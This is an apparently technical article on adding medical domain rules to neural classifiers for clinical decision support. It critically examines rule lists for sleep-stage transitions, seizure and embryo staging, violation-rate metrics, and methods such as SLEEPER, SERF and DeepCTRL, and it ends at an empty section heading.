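# Enforcing domain rules on neural classifiers in clinical decision support: features, loss constraints, post-processing and their limits

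## Why clinical classifiers produce medically implausible outputs

Clinical decision support software gives doctors, nurses and technicians information about a particular patient to help them diagnose, monitor or treat that patient. Some systems are simple, such as those that warn when two drugs interact. Others contain a classifier, a neural network trained on labelled examples to assign each patient, image or stretch of signal to one of a fixed set of classes, such as seizure or no seizure.

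Some of the mistakes classifiers make are medically implausible. A sleep classifier can show a patient going from wide awake to REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, within thirty seconds and then back again. Human experts mislabel sleep too, but less often in that way. A domain rule is a statement from medicine about which outputs, or sequences of outputs, can or should occur, and engineers have tried several ways of making networks follow such rules. However, a few of the outputs that look impossible are correct, and a rule that removes errors can remove those as well.

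In the United States, much of this software falls under medical device law. Congress exempted some decision support from the device definition in 2016, but the exemption leaves out software that analyses a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA's 2026 guidance, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describes such systems as measuring continuously or nearly so. That description fits an overnight sleep recording but generally not a blood pressure reading at a clinic visit.

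### Probabilities, labels and errors

A classifier's last layer produces a number between 0 and 1 for each class. The numbers add up to 1, and the software treats them as probabilities. A separate step then picks the class with the largest number and discards the rest, so a sleep-stage classifier displays "REM" whether the values for REM and Wake are 0.41 and 0.39 or 0.98 and 0.01.

To train the network, developers show it examples that experts have labelled and adjust its internal weights to reduce a penalty, the loss. The usual choice is log loss, or cross-entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the network gave to the expert's label in each of T examples, then

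L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Cross-entropy loss is 0.11 when the classifier gives the expert's label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss. The loss depends only on this probability, so it does not measure whether the rest of the output is medically plausible.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration tends to get worse when new data differ from the training data. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained sleep networks on ordinary laboratory mice and then ran them on mice with narcolepsy and on animals from other laboratories, including rats.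 For one standard network, the F1 score (a measure of correct labelling, averaged over the sleep stages) fell from 89.7 to 76.0, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, rose from 9.4 to 24.2. Although the study used rodents, the problem also applies to any method that weighs a network's probabilities against a rule, because those probabilities may be unreliable in a hospital whose data the network wasn't trained on.

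For rare and dangerous events, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are more informative than accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects. The false-alarm rate is how often it signals an event that isn't there, usually per hour or per day. A detector that classifies every ten-second window and wrongly flags one in a thousand is 99.9% accurate on a patient with no events, but raises between eight and nine false alarms a day.

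Seizure detection is an example. The classifier analyzes an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect seizures that may occupy a few minutes in days of data. *Towards Physiologically Sensible Predictions via the Rule-based Reinforcement Learning Layer* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses three classes: normal, preictal (shortly before a seizure) and ictal (during one). In the paper's data, a patient passes through these classes in order. The starting network was 94% accurate, yet in the recording shown, its output jumps back and forth among all three.

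Heart monitors in intensive care units can also raise implausible alarms. They sound an alarm for rhythms such as ventricular tachycardia, a fast heartbeat that can kill, or asystole, the absence of a heartbeat. A loose electrode can make the electrical trace look like asystole. If the blood pressure trace still shows a regular pulse, the alarm is implausible. Nurses who hear many such alarms may respond more slowly to the real ones.

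### Sleep staging and the hypnogram

Sleep staging is useful for studying rule violations because one night yields nearly a thousand consecutive labels. Sensors record the patient's brain activity, eye movement and muscle tone during sleep. A technician divides the recording into 30-second epochs (distinct from training epochs, which are passes through the training data) and gives each one of five labels: Wake, N1 (lightest sleep), N2, N3 (deep sleep) or REM. The sequence of labels is called a hypnogram.

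van Gorp, van Gilst and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Impact of Inter-Rater Disagreement on Sleep Statistics*, list what reaches the physician along with it: total sleep time, time in each stage, how long the patient took to fall asleep, and REM latency, the time from falling asleep to the first REM epoch. Many reports also count awakenings.

One wrong label can change some of these figures much more than others. If a patient enters REM 90 minutes after falling asleep, a classifier might label every epoch of an eight-hour recording correctly except one N2 epoch, ten minutes after the patient falls asleep, which it labels REM. That is one error in 960 epochs, so accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point, and total sleep time doesn't change. But REM latency falls from 90 minutes to 10, and REM that soon after falling asleep is a diagnostic sign of narcolepsy.

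Measured by agreement with human scoring, sleep-stage classifiers are already about as good as people. Individual scorers agree with a group consensus on 82.6% of epochs, but on only 67.4% of N3 epochs, according to a 2013 study that van Gorp and colleagues cite. *A Deep Generative Model for Five-Class Sleep Staging with Arbitrary Sensor Input* (van Gorp, van Gilst and colleagues, 2024) describes a later model from the same group that reached 85.6% from a single EEG channel. *Hypnos* (2026) compares four more recent systems on the Sleep Heart Health Study, a large American collection of recordings, and reports Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.77 and 0.82.

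### Where the violations come from

The first cause is in the loss. In the standard training objective for a sequence of sleep labels, as given by Sørensen and colleagues, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. Each label's probability depends on the complete input, so the network can use the signal before and after an epoch, but it does not depend on the labels given to neighbouring epochs.

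Suppose an expert labels three consecutive epochs Wake, N1, N2, and the network gives the middle epoch a probability of 0.4 for N1. If the other 0.6 is on Wake, the output is Wake, Wake, N2, which is a harmless error. If it is on REM, the output is the medically implausible sequence Wake, REM, N2. The log loss on the middle epoch is 0.92 in both cases, so training does not favor the harmless error.

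Van Gorp and colleagues (2023) describe a related loss of information. One scorer may label a whole run of epochs N3 while another labels the same run N2. A network trained on both can correctly split each epoch's probability between the two stages, but it can't represent that all the epochs in the run should get the same label. Drawing a label for each epoch from those probabilities produces a patchwork of N2 and N3 that neither scorer would have written.

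Networks do pick up subtle context from the data. Human sleep scorers, for example, follow a convention called "staging back". Once they see definite REM, they also label certain epochs just before it as REM. *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), a validation study in Parkinson's disease and REM sleep behaviour disorder, compared 1,017 REM periods that the model and human scorers had both marked. On average, the model started them about 18 seconds earlier than the humans, and its periods lasted about 35 seconds longer. The study's explanation is that the model has adapted to the convention and doesn't wait for rapid eye movements. But the model has learned a statistical tendency, which makes implausible outputs less likely without ruling them out, and which is weakest where the signal is ambiguous or the patient is unlike those in the training data.

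Labels also flip in ambiguous epochs. *aSAGA* (2023), a paper on the "gray areas" of sleep staging, includes an uncertainty measure based on the gap between the two most probable stages. If REM has a probability of 0.41 and Wake 0.39, a little electrical noise is enough to reverse their order. In a run of such epochs, the hypnogram switches back and forth between stages, and each switch may break a rule.

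It would be natural to blame all this on poor probabilities, but perfect ones would not cure it. Lember and Koloydenko (2010), in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*, restate a long-known result about models in which a hidden sequence of states produces a visible signal. Picking the most probable state at each step maximises the expected number of correct states, and yet the sequence that comes out can have a probability of zero. Here is an invented case with two epochs, in which only four pairs of labels are possible:

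| First epoch | Second epoch | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | Wake | 0.25 |
| Wake | N1 | 0.20 |
| N2 | REM | 0.25 |
| REM | REM | 0.30 |

The most probable label for the first epoch is Wake, with a total probability of 0.45, and for the second it is REM, with 0.55. Choosing each label separately therefore gives Wake followed by REM, an impossible pair that isn't in the table. Its expected number of correct labels is 1.00 out of two, compared with 0.85 for REM followed by REM, the best pair that can occur. Anyone who measures success by counting correct labels will therefore choose the impossible pair.

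### Accuracy can rise while violations persist

In *StageGuard*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often six well-known sleep-staging networks produce implausible label sequences when no rule constrains their outputs. They computed the violation rate, which is the share of consecutive label pairs that break a stated rule, counting jumps from Wake to REM and from REM to non-REM sleep as violations. The rate was 3.6 to 12.3%, depending on the network and the dataset, compared with 2.1% for human experts' labels on the same data. Over a night of 960 epochs, that is roughly 35 to 118 suspect transitions for the networks and 20 for the experts.

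The table shows four of the six networks, with accuracy first and the violation rate second.

| Base classifier | Mice, brain and muscle signals | People, heart and breathing signals | People, contactless radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccuSleep | 89.3% / 8.7% | 76.8% / 8.1% | 68.4% / 12.3% |
| AttnSleep | 91.1% / 4.5% | 79.9% / 4.2% | 72.0% / 7.8% |
| SleepTransformer | 91.3% / 4.9% | 80.3% / 4.6% | 72.7% / 8.5% |
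| U-Sleep | 91.6% / 3.8% | 80.8% / 3.6% | 73.4% / 6.7% |

More accurate networks mostly break the rule less often. However, SleepTransformer is slightly more accurate than AttnSleep on all three datasets and breaks the rule more often on all three. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that higher accuracy doesn't always mean fewer violations. There is stronger evidence that even the most accurate network breaks the rule much more often than the experts do.

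The violation rate could be quite different in a five-stage hypnogram from a sleep clinic, because Wang and colleagues merged N1, N2 and N3 into a single non-REM class, the mouse epochs last four seconds, and none of the three datasets is human EEG.

Zhu and colleagues studied the same question during training by saving copies of a sleep-staging network after different numbers of passes through the data, up to 100. They counted the banned transitions each copy predicted, using their own, longer list. The share of banned transitions fell as training went on, but a noticeable portion remained in the last copy. They conclude that the network does not become more accurate by specifically removing impossible predictions.

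### From signal to displayed label

If training on more labels doesn't make a classifier follow a medical rule, developers have to add the rule themselves. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) sorts the ways to do this by where the knowledge enters: the training data, the range of models the network can represent, the learning algorithm, or the final output. *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2022) uses the first three categories, which in a neural network amount to the input, the structure and the loss.

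For example, a patient may have been in bed for ten minutes, still awake and lying quietly with eyes closed. At 128 samples per second, each sensor channel produces 3,840 numbers per 30-second epoch, which the software filters and passes to the network.

- Features: developers can add an input that they compute from the rule or its context, such as the time since the patient fell asleep.
- Loss: during training, long before this patient arrived, they could have added a term that grows when predictions break the rule.
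- Network structure: they can build the layers so that certain outputs cannot arise.

The network then outputs five probabilities: REM 0.41, Wake 0.39, N1 0.15, N2 0.04, N3 0.01. REM has the highest probability, and the previous label was Wake.

- Output: a post-processing step can compare the two labels, or the whole night's sequence, and change the result before anyone sees it.

Suppose a sleep-staging classifier labels an epoch as REM while the patient is still awake. Without features, loss constraints or post-processing to enforce domain rules, that label goes onto the hypnogram. The software then treats the epoch as sleep onset and reports a REM latency of zero minutes.

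## What a domain rule claims: impossible, rare or only unusual

Whether the software should have blocked that REM label depends on whether the rule against it means that patients never do this or only that scorers don't record it. Both kinds of rule can end up on the same list of banned outputs.

### Five kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | What an exception means |
|---|---|---|
| Logical or labelling convention | Each 30-second epoch gets exactly one sleep stage | The software has a bug, or someone labelled the data under another convention |
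| Physical impossibility | A heart that is producing a regular pulse has not stopped | A sensor or the classifier is wrong |
| Statistical rarity in a stated population | Healthy adults seldom go straight from Wake to REM | An error, a harmless oddity or a sign of disease |
| Treatment threshold | A potassium level above 6.5 mmol/L is an emergency | The patient's circumstances differ, or the guideline has changed |
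| Assumed direction of effect | The higher the blood pressure, the higher the risk | The assumption fails in this range or for these patients |

A hard rule forbids an output, while a soft rule penalizes it but still allows it. Physical impossibilities can be hard rules, and so can conventions if the new data follow the same convention as the old. Rarities, treatment thresholds and directions of effect all have real exceptions, so a hard rule based on one of them will eventually forbid a correct output.

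Anyone who claims that something is rare also has to say in which population. According to Wang and colleagues, their list of rare transitions would have to be completely rebuilt before it was used on newborns, because newborns' sleep is so different from adults'.

A rule about the direction of an effect can be wrong in some settings without anyone noticing. Higher blood pressure means a higher risk of stroke over decades, but in an intensive care unit, very low pressure can mean that the patient is in shock. If developers force a network's risk score to rise with blood pressure, that patient's low reading will reduce the score when it should increase it.

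### Two lists of suspect sleep transitions

Zhu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both penalise a direct change from Wake to REM, but only Zhu and colleagues call it impossible. Wang and colleagues say it is rare in healthy people and happens mostly in narcolepsy or after extreme sleep deprivation, so software should discourage it without ruling it out.

The two lists also differ in their other entries. Wang and colleagues have only one other entry, the transition from REM to any non-REM stage. Zhu and colleagues list eight transitions and call all of them impossible.

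We can check the eight "impossible" transitions against published sleep recordings. *The effects of exercise on dynamic sleep morphology* (Kishi, Togo and colleagues, 2013) reports how often each sleep stage was followed by each of the others in 16 healthy women. The table gives the paper's figures for the eight transitions on an ordinary night.

| Banned transition | Share of all exits from the starting stage |
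|---|---|
| Wake → N3 | 0.3% |
| Wake → REM | 1.7% |
| N1 → N3 | 0.2% |
| N1 → REM | 20.4% |
| N2 → Wake | 22.7% |
| N3 → N1 | 0.7% |
| REM → N1 | 66.3% |
| REM → N3 | 0.0% |

Three of the eight transitions are common, and REM to N1 is the usual way out of REM. The other five are rare. The study had only 16 women and one scorer, so a few scoring errors could account for some of them. But even REM to N3, which didn't occur on the ordinary night, occurred on a second night after the women had exercised.

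The oddest rule on the list bans the transition from N2 to Wake, though it allows waking from N1, N3 or REM. A noise can wake someone from N2, and such awakenings are common even in healthy sleepers. In *Sleep Stage Transitions and Sleep-Dependent Memory Consolidation in Children with Narcolepsy–Cataplexy* (Gagnon, Rey and colleagues, 2023), the 23 healthy children in the comparison group went directly from N2 to Wake 1.18 times per hour of sleep, or about ten times a night.

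In discussing their results, Zhu and colleagues also call the transition from N2 to REM impossible, although their list allows it. If both the list and this claim were right, a sleeper could reach REM only from N3, but the healthy women never went from N3 to REM on the ordinary night.

A common transition between sleep stages can look rare, depending on how its frequency is stated. *Sleep as a random walk* (2021) gives both the chance of each next stage when the sleeper changes stage and the chance from one 30-second epoch to the next, which includes staying in the same stage. In *Trait-like individual signatures dominate sleep EEG over insomnia-specific features* (2026), good sleepers in N2 were still in N2 at the next epoch 92.6% of the time. If 22.7% of the remaining cases lead to Wake, fewer than 2% of N2 epochs come just before Wake. Almost every change of stage is rare from one epoch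 to the next, so this low figure doesn't make the transition unusual among stage changes.

In Wang and colleagues' training labels, wake followed 5.2% of non-REM epochs in the mice, and 6.4% and 7.1% in the two groups of people. These figures don't separate N2 from the other non-REM stages, but they show that waking from non-REM sleep is ordinary.

Their second entry, REM to non-REM, has a similar problem. In Kishi and colleagues' study of women, 82% of exits from REM led to a non-REM stage, and in Gagnon and colleagues' study of healthy children, about 64% did. The share was only 19% in the mouse labels, so the rule may suit mice. But it was 21 to 23% in the same paper's human labels, far below both of the other human studies. Merging the non-REM stages can't explain the gap, because the 82% and 64% already combine them.

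Whether a transition from Wake to REM is strange depends on when it happens. In the healthy children, 19% of all entries into REM came straight from Wake, about three a night. But none of these children is known to have entered their first REM period that way. Twenty entered it from N2, and the other three have no recorded stage before it. Among 21 children with narcolepsy, 19 entered their first REM period from Wake or N1. A much better rule would therefore be that healthy children do not enter the first REM period of the night from Wake or N1.

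Wang and colleagues equate a direct change from Wake to REM with a sleep-onset REM period (SOREMP), which is REM sleep that begins abnormally soon after a person falls asleep (within 15 minutes, according to Gagnon and colleagues). But a child who wakes briefly at five in the morning and goes straight back into REM has made that change without having a SOREMP. Of those 19 children with narcolepsy, 17 went through N1 first, so their first entry into REM isn't on the list.

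A rule about pairs of labels has too little context to separate these cases. Yetton, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) looked for the best way to predict the next sleep stage in 3,202 nights from people outside clinics, in *Quantifying sleep architecture dynamics and individual differences*. Of the models based on earlier stages, the best used the previous two stages and the length of the most recent one. With two stages, software can at least distinguish REM-Wake-REM from N2-Wake-REM.

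Transitions from Wake to REM aren't a general sign of bad sleep either. *Hyperarousal features in the sleep architecture of individuals with and without insomnia* (2024) found fewer of them in people with insomnia than in people without it, and the 2026 insomnia study found the same in its more severe group. This is probably partly because people with insomnia tend to stay awake once they wake, which makes every transition out of Wake less likely.

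### Bans that come from the labels

Zhu and colleagues have a second list, for seizures. It bans going from normal straight to ictal, from preictal back to normal, and from ictal back to either. Taken literally, the bans on leaving the ictal state mean that a seizure never ends. They say they left the return from ictal to normal out of their dataset, so the ban on that transition reflects how they cut the recordings rather than a fact about epilepsy.

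The ban on going from preictal to normal is also a convention. Annotators label a stretch of EEG preictal because the rest of the recording shows that a seizure followed it. A bedside monitor has to label the EEG before the rest of the recording exists. If it wrongly displays "preictal", the ban prevents the software from withdrawing the warning.

The rule in embryo staging that the number of cells never falls sounds much more physical. Many fertility clinics grow embryos in incubators that photograph them every 10 or 15 minutes, and the timing of the cell divisions helps embryologists choose which embryo to transfer. *Multi-Task Deep Learning with Dynamic Programming for Embryo Early Development Stage Classification* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) and *Embryo staging with weakly-supervised region selection and dynamically-decoded predictions* (Lau, Ng and colleagues, 2019) both prevent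 the predicted stage from falling from one frame to the next. Liu and colleagues' software always enforces this rule, although they say only that it "usually holds in practice".

The exception is reverse cleavage, in which two cells merge back into one or a division fails to finish. Estimates of how often it happens fall into two groups:

- Desai, Ploskonka and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of embryo morphokinetics, multinucleation and cleavage anomalies using continuous time-lapse monitoring*, saw it in 7% of 648 embryos.
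- Jin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence, dynamics and recurrences of reverse cleavage*, report 25.9% of 1,453 blastocysts (embryos five or six days old). They also give the count as 400, which would be 27.5%.
- Jin and colleagues cite two other studies, with rates of 6.8% and 27.4%.

Nobody has explained the fourfold difference, though Jin and colleagues suggest that acidity, temperature and other culture conditions may affect how often cells fuse. Even a rate of 7% is too high to justify a hard rule.

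The rule fit Lau and colleagues' data because of how the frames were labelled. An embryologist had noted when each embryo was first seen at each stage, and every frame was given the latest stage reached so far. The labels therefore could not show a later fall in the number of cells, and testing against them cannot reveal any harm from requiring that predictions never fall. Such falls do occur in embryos that develop successfully. All the embryos that Jin and colleagues counted had become blastocysts, and about a quarter had gone backwards on the way. This is evidence against Lau and colleagues' own explanation, which is that clinics discard the embryos that fail to develop and the rest only advance.

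The knowledge was readily available to both software teams. Lei Jin and Bo Huang worked on both the 2019 software from their hospital and the 2022 count. Nina Desai worked on both the 2014 study and the software that Lau and colleagues describe.

Embryologists may well want to see these events. Jin and colleagues found that blastocysts with reverse cleavage were of lower quality on average but had normal chromosomes as often as the others, and they advise against discarding them. Earlier studies they cite, all small, found very few pregnancies after transfer. Some reverse cleavages would not break the rule in either program, because both put all embryos with more than four cells into one class, so a fall from six cells to five does not change the class.

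A stricter rule, that embryos must pass through every cell count in turn, would fail for another reason. *Developmental perturbation in human embryos* (2024), a review of time-lapse imaging findings, reports that a cell divides directly into three in 4 to 6% of cases.

### Measuring violations

Besides the violation rate, Wang and colleagues use a fragmentation index. For a hypnogram with T epochs, which has T − 1 pairs of consecutive labels, the formulas are:

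violation rate = (number of pairs on the list of suspect transitions) / (T − 1)

fragmentation index = (number of pairs whose two labels differ) / (T − 1)

Here is an invented sequence of ten epochs: Wake, N1, N2, N2, Wake, N1, REM, REM, N1, N2. It has nine pairs of adjacent epochs, and the label changes in seven of them, so the fragmentation index is 7/9, or 0.78. After merging N1, N2 and N3 into one non-REM class, five changes remain and the index is 0.56.

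The violation rate depends on which list is used. Three of the nine pairs (N2 to Wake, N1 to REM and REM to N1) are on the list of eight, which gives 33%. Only REM to N1 is on the list of two, which gives 11%. Yet Kishi and colleagues often found all the changes in this sequence in healthy women, although five minutes would normally contain far fewer of them.

The same thing happens with real nights. In the healthy children whom Gagnon and colleagues recorded, the eight banned transitions occurred 4.0 times per hour of sleep in total, and the two suspect ones 1.6 times. About a quarter of all the stage changes in these children were "impossible". An hour has 120 epochs, so the experts who scored those nights broke the first list of rules in roughly 3% of epochs and the second in roughly 1%.

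Zero is therefore the wrong target. It is also easy to reach, because a program that labels the whole night N2 has a violation rate and a fragmentation index of zero. A better reference is the expert violation rate, which Wang and colleagues give as 2.1% for their data. With their full method, the networks' rates fell to between 0.1 and 0.8%, so the corrected hypnograms contain fewer than half as many of these transitions as the experts marked.

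The 2.1% figure is doubtful. In the mouse labels, REM follows 0.3% of Wake epochs and non-REM follows 1.8% of REM epochs, so a weighted average of the two cannot reach 2.1%. The human labels give a rate of about 1%, but the figures behind it imply that people spend slightly more of the night in REM than in non-REM sleep, whereas the healthy children in the narcolepsy study spent a fifth of their sleep in REM. If the experts' real rate is nearer 1%, the unconstrained networks look even worse by comparison.

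Developers who want a reference rate for rule violations should calculate it from their own experts' labels, using their own list of rules and the kind of patient they expect. Even then, the rate includes the experts' mistakes as well as real events that break the rules, and a network can match it while putting its violations in the wrong places.

A low fragmentation index isn't always good either, because software that smooths healthy children and children with narcolepsy to the same value hides a symptom. Gagnon and colleagues counted 15.5 stage changes per hour of sleep in the healthy children and 22.9 in those with narcolepsy, which correspond to indices of about 0.13 and 0.19.

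### Rules with hidden conditions and rules that expire

A defeasible rule applies by default, but further facts can override it. The potassium threshold is an example. A very high level of potassium in the blood can stop the heart, so a rule might require emergency treatment for any result above 6.5 mmol/L. This rule holds only if the result reflects the patient's actual potassium level. If red blood cells burst in the sample tube, they release potassium, and the laboratory reports a dangerous level for someone who is well. Software that receives only the number cannot detect this error. A doctor who suspects it can check the patient's heart tracing and order a second sample.

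Missing background facts are a practical problem for the medical language model in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, 2026), which was trained to avoid unsafe recommendations, such as those that would worsen high potassium. Part of the paper's scoring system uses fixed limits from clinical reference ranges. In one test, the researchers removed 30% of the laboratory results, other illnesses and current medicines from the case descriptions, and made the notes messier and the abbreviations ambiguous. The share of answers that the scoring system judged free of violations fell from 90.8% to 84.2%. Because the test combined these changes, it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the missing facts. The cases were also synthetic, and in a real hospital the software may not even record that a fact is missing.

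Other rules become outdated. Abdullah and colleagues built their scoring system from fixed versions of several medical databases, and they warn that it can rate a dangerous drug combination as safe if doctors began using the combination after those versions came out. An update requires rebuilding the scoring system and retraining the language model.

In sleep staging, a rule about transitions can become outdated when the scoring manual changes. The 1968 manual divided deep sleep into stages 3 and 4. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's 2007 manual merged them into N3, so rules about moving between stages 3 and 4 no longer apply. According to Yetton and colleagues, scorers using the newer criteria also mark more wakefulness during the night, more stage 1 and more deep sleep, and less stage 2. The same night can therefore produce different transitions under the two manuals, and a list of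 rare transitions based on old recordings may be wrong for new ones. The figures from Kishi and colleagues have the same weakness, because their scorer used the 1968 manual and they merged stages 3 and 4 afterwards to approximate the current one.

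## Rules as input features and internal representations

A list of banned transitions applies the same way whenever in the night a jump from Wake to REM happens. Developers can instead give the network the facts that a rule depends on and let training determine how much they matter. A rule-conditioned feature is an input or internal representation computed from a rule, or from the context that the rule refers to.

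Deep sleep is a convenient example because the scoring manual defines it with a number. A technician scores N3 when slow waves, which are large, slow swings in the EEG, fill at least 20% of the epoch. Developers can pass this rule to a network in three forms:

- Measurement: an algorithm finds the slow waves and adds their share of the epoch, say 0.27, to the input.
- Flag: the extra input is 1 if the share is at least 20% and 0 if it isn't, so shares of 0.21 and 0.80 look the same to the network.
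- Rule encoder: one part of the network learns a representation that helps to satisfy the rule, another part learns from the labelled examples, and the network mixes the two.

Researchers have used flags for decades, but Dash and colleagues describe two weaknesses. First, separate flags lose the connection between the facts behind them. If one flag records a sleep spindle (a short burst of fast EEG activity typical of N2) and another records a brief arousal, the flags don't show which came first unless someone adds a third flag for the order. Second, because combinations need their own flags, the number of possible flags soon becomes huge. With 240 flags there are 28,680 pairs, so developers usually select the useful flags before they train the network.

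### Two sleep-staging systems built on expert rules

*SLEEPER* (Al-Hussaini, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) aims to stage sleep about as well as a neural network while giving reasons a clinician can check. It starts with 240 flags. Twelve record whether spindles last more than 3, 6, 12 or 18 seconds in total in each of three pairs of EEG channels, and another twelve do the same for slow waves. The rest cover signal power in four frequency bands, amplitude, and a statistic that picks up outlying values, with cut-offs at fixed percentiles of the training data.

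The paper calls these flags rules, but none of them mentions a sleep stage, let alone a sequence of stages. They describe what an epoch looks like. The system uses them as follows:

1. The researchers train an ordinary convolutional network to stage sleep and then remove its last layer. The remaining layers turn each epoch into a list of 2,496 numbers, called an embedding.
2. A statistical test keeps the 96 flags that best separate the stages.
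3. For each flag, the software adds up the embeddings of all the training epochs in which the flag is 1. The sum is that flag's prototype.
4. For a new epoch with embedding h, the software computes the cosine similarity to each prototype p, which is (h · p) / (‖h‖ ‖p‖). It is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction.
5. A small decision tree assigns the stage from the 96 similarities.

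The published tree first splits epochs by whether their similarity to "slow waves for more than 3 seconds, central channels" is at least 0.56. Experts had given the label N3 to 78% of the epochs at or above that value, compared with 6% of those below it.

*SERF* (Al-Hussaini and Mitchell, 2022) replaced the flags with measurements, 87 before selection and 78 after. It also used a network that takes neighbouring epochs into account. Both papers include results for ISRUC, a public collection of recordings from 100 people with signs of sleep disorders. The table gives the share of epochs on which each method agreed with the human scorer.

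| Method | SLEEPER (flags) | SERF (measurements) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on the expert features alone | 67.1% | 71.6% |
| Decision tree on the features combined with the embedding | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) on the same combination | 80.1% | 81.9% |
| Base classifier, no expert features | 82.4% | 83.1% |

In the SLEEPER test, a second human expert agreed with the first on 83.0% of the epochs, so both systems come fairly close to human agreement, but neither outperforms the network inside it. The performance lost by using a readable tree also varies by sleep stage. With boosted trees, SERF found 87.0% of the REM epochs, while its own base classifier found 95.6%.

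Al-Hussaini and Mitchell say that SERF performs within 2% of the best black-box networks. That is roughly true on ISRUC, but on their other dataset, Sleep-EDF Expanded, the same boosted trees reached 82.3% and the base classifier 86.4%. They attribute the larger gap to the recordings, which have four channels instead of nine, so the software can't compute some of the features. Both papers tested on a single random tenth of the patients, or about ten people in ISRUC, which is too few to take a one-point difference seriously.

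Spindles show how much the choice between a flag and a measurement can matter. They help to define N2, yet the statistical test discarded all twelve spindle flags. Al-Hussaini and colleagues suggest that spindles hidden in other stages made them a poor guide. The cut-offs may also have been too high. The paper says a spindle lasts 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so an epoch with one or two spindles can't exceed even the lowest cut-off of 3 seconds. When SERF used measured values instead, a spindle feature became the third most influential in its boosted trees, mainly for recognising REM, where spindles should be absent.

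A clinician could easily misunderstand either tree, because the software doesn't measure the slow waves in a new recording. SLEEPER computes how similar an epoch's embedding is to those of earlier epochs that had slow waves. SERF fits a matrix T during training so that the features multiplied by T approximate the embedding, and then gives the tree the new epoch's embedding h multiplied by the transpose of T. A node marked "slow waves ≥ 0.01" therefore tests one of these scores, not a duration or other amount of slow waves. The score can be high for an epoch without slow waves if its embedding is otherwise similar to those of N3 epochs.

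Neither system contains a rule about transitions between sleep stages, and neither paper reports transition counts. A tree of this kind can put Wake next to REM even when the reason for each label is understandable.

### DeepCTRL and the separate rule encoder

*Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepCTRL, a method that lets the user change a rule's strength after training. Until then, developers who added a penalty for breaking a rule had to choose the penalty's weight before training and retrain the network to change it.

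DeepCTRL passes the same patient data through two encoders. The data encoder produces a representation z_d, and the rule encoder produces z_r. A number α between 0 and 1 scales them before the network joins them end to end:

z = [α z_r , (1 − α) z_d]

A final block of layers turns z into the prediction. The same α also divides the training loss between the rule and the diagnosis:

L = α L_rule + ρ (1 − α) L_task

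Here L_task is the ordinary loss, L_rule grows when the prediction breaks the rule, and ρ is the ratio of the two at the start of training, which puts them on the same scale. The rule encoder learns about the rule only through L_rule, rather than receiving it as an input, so DeepCTRL is partly a training penalty.

During training, the software draws a new α for each small batch of patients. Seo and colleagues draw it from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts about four-fifths of the draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. Most training therefore happens near the extremes, so each encoder learns a distinct role. They found that drawing α uniformly from the whole range worked less well. After training, the user picks one α. A value of 0 removes the rule encoder's contribution, and a value of 1 removes the data encoder's.

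The medical test used 70,000 patient records, half from people with cardiovascular disease. The network predicted the disease from 11 facts about each patient, such as age, cholesterol and systolic blood pressure. The rule was that higher systolic pressure should mean higher predicted risk. To check it, the software raised a patient's systolic pressure by a random amount of up to 10%, ran the network again, and added a penalty if the predicted risk fell.

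Seo and colleagues then divided the patients at 129.5 mmHg. Patients fit the rule if they were ill with a higher pressure or healthy with a lower one. The researchers trained the network on a source group in which most patients did not fit the rule, then applied it to three target groups without retraining.

| Group | Patients who fit the rule | Value of α with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 30% | 0 |
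| Target 1 | 77% | 1 |
| Target 2 | 50% | Between 0 and 1 |
| Target 3 | 40% | About 0.5 |

On the source group, a network trained without the rule beat DeepCTRL at every α. On Target 1, the error fell steadily as α rose, even when the researchers raised α beyond its normal range, to 1.4.

The experiment shows that the control works, but it is weak evidence that a hospital would benefit. Seo and colleagues used the diagnosis itself to sort the patients, producing a training set in which high blood pressure goes with good health. A network trained on those patients learns something false about most of Target 1, so almost any correction would help. Some of the gain may come from reducing the data encoder's influence. A network that gave everyone the same risk would never incur the penalty, and could still do better than one that was confidently wrong. A new hospital would also have trouble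 choosing α, because the best values in the table come from comparing predictions with known diagnoses, which it wouldn't yet have for its new patients.

The same paper also reports a less artificial test, sales forecasting with the rule that a higher price means lower sales. The rule reduced the error for products whose sales clearly fell when the price rose, but increased it when the test included products with a weaker link between price and sales.

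Later projects have tried to encode larger bodies of knowledge. Glauer, West and colleagues (2022), in *ESC-Rules*, point out that someone has to write each DeepCTRL rule by hand. Their system takes constraints from an ontology (a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations) and learns readable weighted rules that predict how well stop-smoking programmes will work. It was slightly less accurate than an ordinary deep network. Irwin, in a doctoral thesis, builds clinical ontologies into a Transformer that follows the steps of stroke care, and reports better performance and closer adherence to guidelines than standard baselines.

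*Knowledge, Rules and Their Embeddings* (2026) has a rule encoder in a fuller sense, because the rules and the patient's data have separate encoders. Its network, RiJEPA, predicts the data slightly less well than it would without the rules. The developers accept this because they believe the rules steer the network away from statistical shortcuts that contradict clinical knowledge. If they are right, the benefit should appear when the network is used on new patients, as a benefit did in Seo and colleagues' Target 1.

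### Context windows

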